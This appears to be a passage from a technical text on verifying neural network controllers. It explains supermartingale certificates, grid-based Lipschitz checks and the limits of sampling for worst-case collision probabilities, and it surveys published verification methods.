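A simulation cannot continue until every choice in the model is resolved. The neural network resolves the controller's choices, but if another driver's behaviour is unknown, the simulation program has to assume some behaviour for that driver.

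Suppose the other driver passes ten junctions and can turn left or right at each, and only one sequence of turns leads to a collision. A hostile driver can choose that sequence, so the worst-case collision probability is 1. If turns are instead simulated at random, with left and right equally likely, about one run in 1,024 ends in a collision. More runs make this estimate more precise, but it converges to 1/1,024 rather than to the worst-case probability.

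The exhaustive calculation is easy here because the model needs only about 20 states, which record the next junction and whether every turn so far has been the dangerous one. Value iteration compares the two turns in each state and returns 1. A simulation could instead test many fixed strategies for the driver, but with 30 junctions there are more than a billion, and the worst strategy it finds gives only an estimate of a lower bound on the worst case.

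Klauck (2022), in *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning*, explains that many statistical tools make such choices at random by default. The tool described there warns the user when it does so. The reported error bound is still correct, but it applies to a driver who chooses at random.

A range of starting positions raises the same problem. In the road-to-the-wall example, a vehicle that starts at a random point in the first 6 metres crashes with probability 0.013, but one that starts at 2.8 metres crashes with probability 0.1. Sampling cannot replace the model checker in the cell-based methods either, because their upper bounds come from an adversary that picks the worst point in each cell.

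### A function that falls on average

Certificates can cover a whole region of starting states. Suppose a robot moves along a row of squares with a charging station at one end and a drop at the other, four squares away. Each move takes it one square towards the station with probability 0.8 and one square towards the drop with probability 0.2. It stops when it reaches either end.

Let x be its distance from the station, and define V(x) = 3ˣ⁻¹. After one move, the expected value of V is

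0.2 × 3V(x) + 0.8 × V(x)/3 = 0.867 V(x)

so V falls on average from every square between the two ends. It starts at 1 if the robot is next to the station, and it is 27 at the drop. If the robot fell with a probability above 1/27, the average of V would have to rise above 1, which is impossible. The same argument works from the other squares:

| Distance from station | V | Expected V after one move | Upper bound on falling (V/27) | Real probability |
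|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.111 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.8 | 0.333 | 0.247 |

The bounds are loose, but the calculation would be the same for a path with a million squares. These certificates are named after supermartingales, which are random quantities whose expected next value is never higher than their current value.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use certificates to prove that a system reaches a target region before any unsafe state with probability at least p. They require a continuous function V that satisfies four conditions:

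1. V(x) ≥ 0 in every state x.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed c > 0, the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(x) − c. This must hold in every state x outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

The proof uses an inequality for nonnegative supermartingales. From a starting state x₀, the probability that V ever reaches a level λ is at most V(x₀)/λ. With λ = 1/(1 − p), this is at most 1 − p. Since V cannot fall below 0, it cannot keep dropping by c on average, so the run must eventually reach the target or the level λ.

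The guarantee has no time limit, but it applies only until the system first reaches the target. A pendulum that reaches its target region and later falls over still counts as a success. To prove that a system stays safe forever, the engineer can leave out the target and require only that V does not rise on average.

### The grid returns

One line of algebra was enough to check the fourth condition for the robot. Real systems have complicated equations and neural controllers, so Žikelić and colleagues train a second neural network to serve as V. A verifier checks whether this network satisfies the conditions. If it doesn't, the verifier adds the states that violate them to the training data, and training continues. This resembles the refinement loop for planning problems, except that each round changes the certificate instead of splitting abstract states.

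Checking V at sample points is not enough, for the same reason that midpoints were not enough on the road to the wall. The verifier lays a grid over the state space so that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. At each relevant grid point x, it then requires a larger fall than the theorem does:

expected V after the next step < V(x) − τK

where K = L_V × (L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1)

L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants for the certificate V, the equations of motion and the policy, respectively. Moving from a grid point to a state at distance τ changes V by at most τL_V. It also changes the policy's action by at most τL_π and the next state by at most τL_f(L_π + 1), so V at the next state changes by at most τL_V L_f(L_π + 1). The two changes in V add up to at most τK, so the extra margin covers every state between the grid points.

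The margin can require a very fine grid. If L_V = 5, L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 4, then K = 35. If V falls by 0.1 per step on average, τ must be below 0.1/35, or about 0.003. A square state space 3 units wide then needs about 1.1 million grid points. A four-dimensional state space with the same width and constants would need about 19 trillion.

This kind of certificate still requires dividing up the state space, but each part takes less work to handle because the verifier can check every grid point separately and never stores the probability of moving from one cell to another. Error also does not build up from step to step, so the result can cover an unlimited time.

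The policy must have a Lipschitz constant, which rules out networks that switch abruptly between separate actions, as the Racetrack and VerticalCAS networks do. The method suits controllers whose output, such as a motor force, changes gradually.

High success probabilities are also hard to prove because they require a very fine grid. For a probability of 0.999999, V must climb from at most 1 in the starting states to at least a million in the unsafe ones, which gives it a large Lipschitz constant. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) work with the logarithm of V, which has to climb only from 0 to 13.8. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants, and they report much higher verified probabilities than earlier methods.

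Abate checks certificates with a solver instead of a grid, and presents certificates as a way to avoid finite abstractions and the explosion in their size. Abate also cites proofs that suitable certificates must exist for some kinds of property. Even then, a network of a given size may not be able to represent the certificate, and training may not find it.

### Two variables and unlimited time

Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on three tasks, each with two state variables. For comparison, they adapted an older method that first proves that the system reaches its target and considers the unsafe states only afterwards. These are the highest success probabilities that each method could prove:

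| Task | Older method | Žikelić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear system with limited control force | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Steering around two obstacles | none | 90.4% |

The guarantees therefore still allow failure probabilities of 7% to 10%. The linear task looks easy, because the system starts at most 0.05 units from its target, while the unsafe states are more than a unit away. Its real failure probability may be far lower than 6.7%.

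In all three tasks, the program could adjust the controller while training the certificate. In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues first tried to verify three poorly trained controllers without changing them, and the program found no certificate for any of them. When it could adjust the controllers, it proved success probabilities of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but it still failed on the pendulum.

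A failed search returns "unknown" whether the controller is bad, the grid is too coarse or the training was unlucky, so it does not show that the controller is unsafe. With MOSAIC, an engineer at least gets an upper bound for every starting region and can see where it is high.

Newer work extends the method to other kinds of system and query. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) learns certificates for continuous-time systems. If V is at most 1 at the start and at least β in the unsafe states, the success probability is at least 1 − 1/β, the same bound as before, with β in place of 1/(1 − p). *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) lets the certificate depend on both time and state. This is useful for queries with a horizon, because a state that is dangerous with 100 steps left may be harmless with one left.

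### Where enumeration fits among current methods

Most tools for verifying neural policies do not compute failure probabilities over time. Marzari and colleagues classify methods by how many steps they consider and what kind of guarantee they give. Most of the tools they list check a single decision, such as whether a network could choose "forward" for any sensor reading that indicates an obstacle ahead. These tools do not need a model of the environment, but even this check is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

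The types of network that each group can handle also differ:

| What the method checks | Networks covered in the survey |
|---|---|
| One decision | Mainly fully connected and convolutional networks; a few tools handle recurrent ones, and one handles transformers but is not ready for use on trained policies |
| Behaviour over many steps | Fully connected networks, sometimes simplified first or combined with a certificate |
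| All inputs that lead to an unsafe action | Fully connected networks |

The methods in the last row find the inputs for which one decision is unsafe, without measuring how often the system encounters them. Marzari and colleagues call this task "enumeration", but COOL-MC enumerates something different, the states a system can reach.

Accepting an incomplete answer also saves a lot of time here. On a network for vertical collision avoidance, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find the whole unsafe region. A sampling-based method found about 90% of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

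A query about behaviour over many steps can also make the model larger. A model checker translates a complicated temporal-logic query into an automaton that records which parts of the query the system has fulfilled. It then pairs every state of the model with every state of the automaton. If a drone must visit ten places in any order, the automaton needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to track which places the drone has visited, so a model with a million states could grow to about a billion. A plain crash query avoids this growth because it needs almost no memory. Sampling largely avoids it too, because each run needs to track only the automaton's current state.

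State enumeration works well for networks that choose discrete actions from a few integer inputs, and its results can account for very rare failures and adversarial opponents. Recurrent networks are harder to enumerate because they have internal memory. In principle, sampling can handle them by carrying that memory through each run, but it still cannot find the worst-case opponent.

Marzari and colleagues compared the speed of single-decision tools on shared test problems, but they found no standard benchmarks for behaviour over many steps. The published results for Racetrack, the pendulum and VerticalCAS come from different models and queries, so we cannot use them to judge which method would do best on the same controller.
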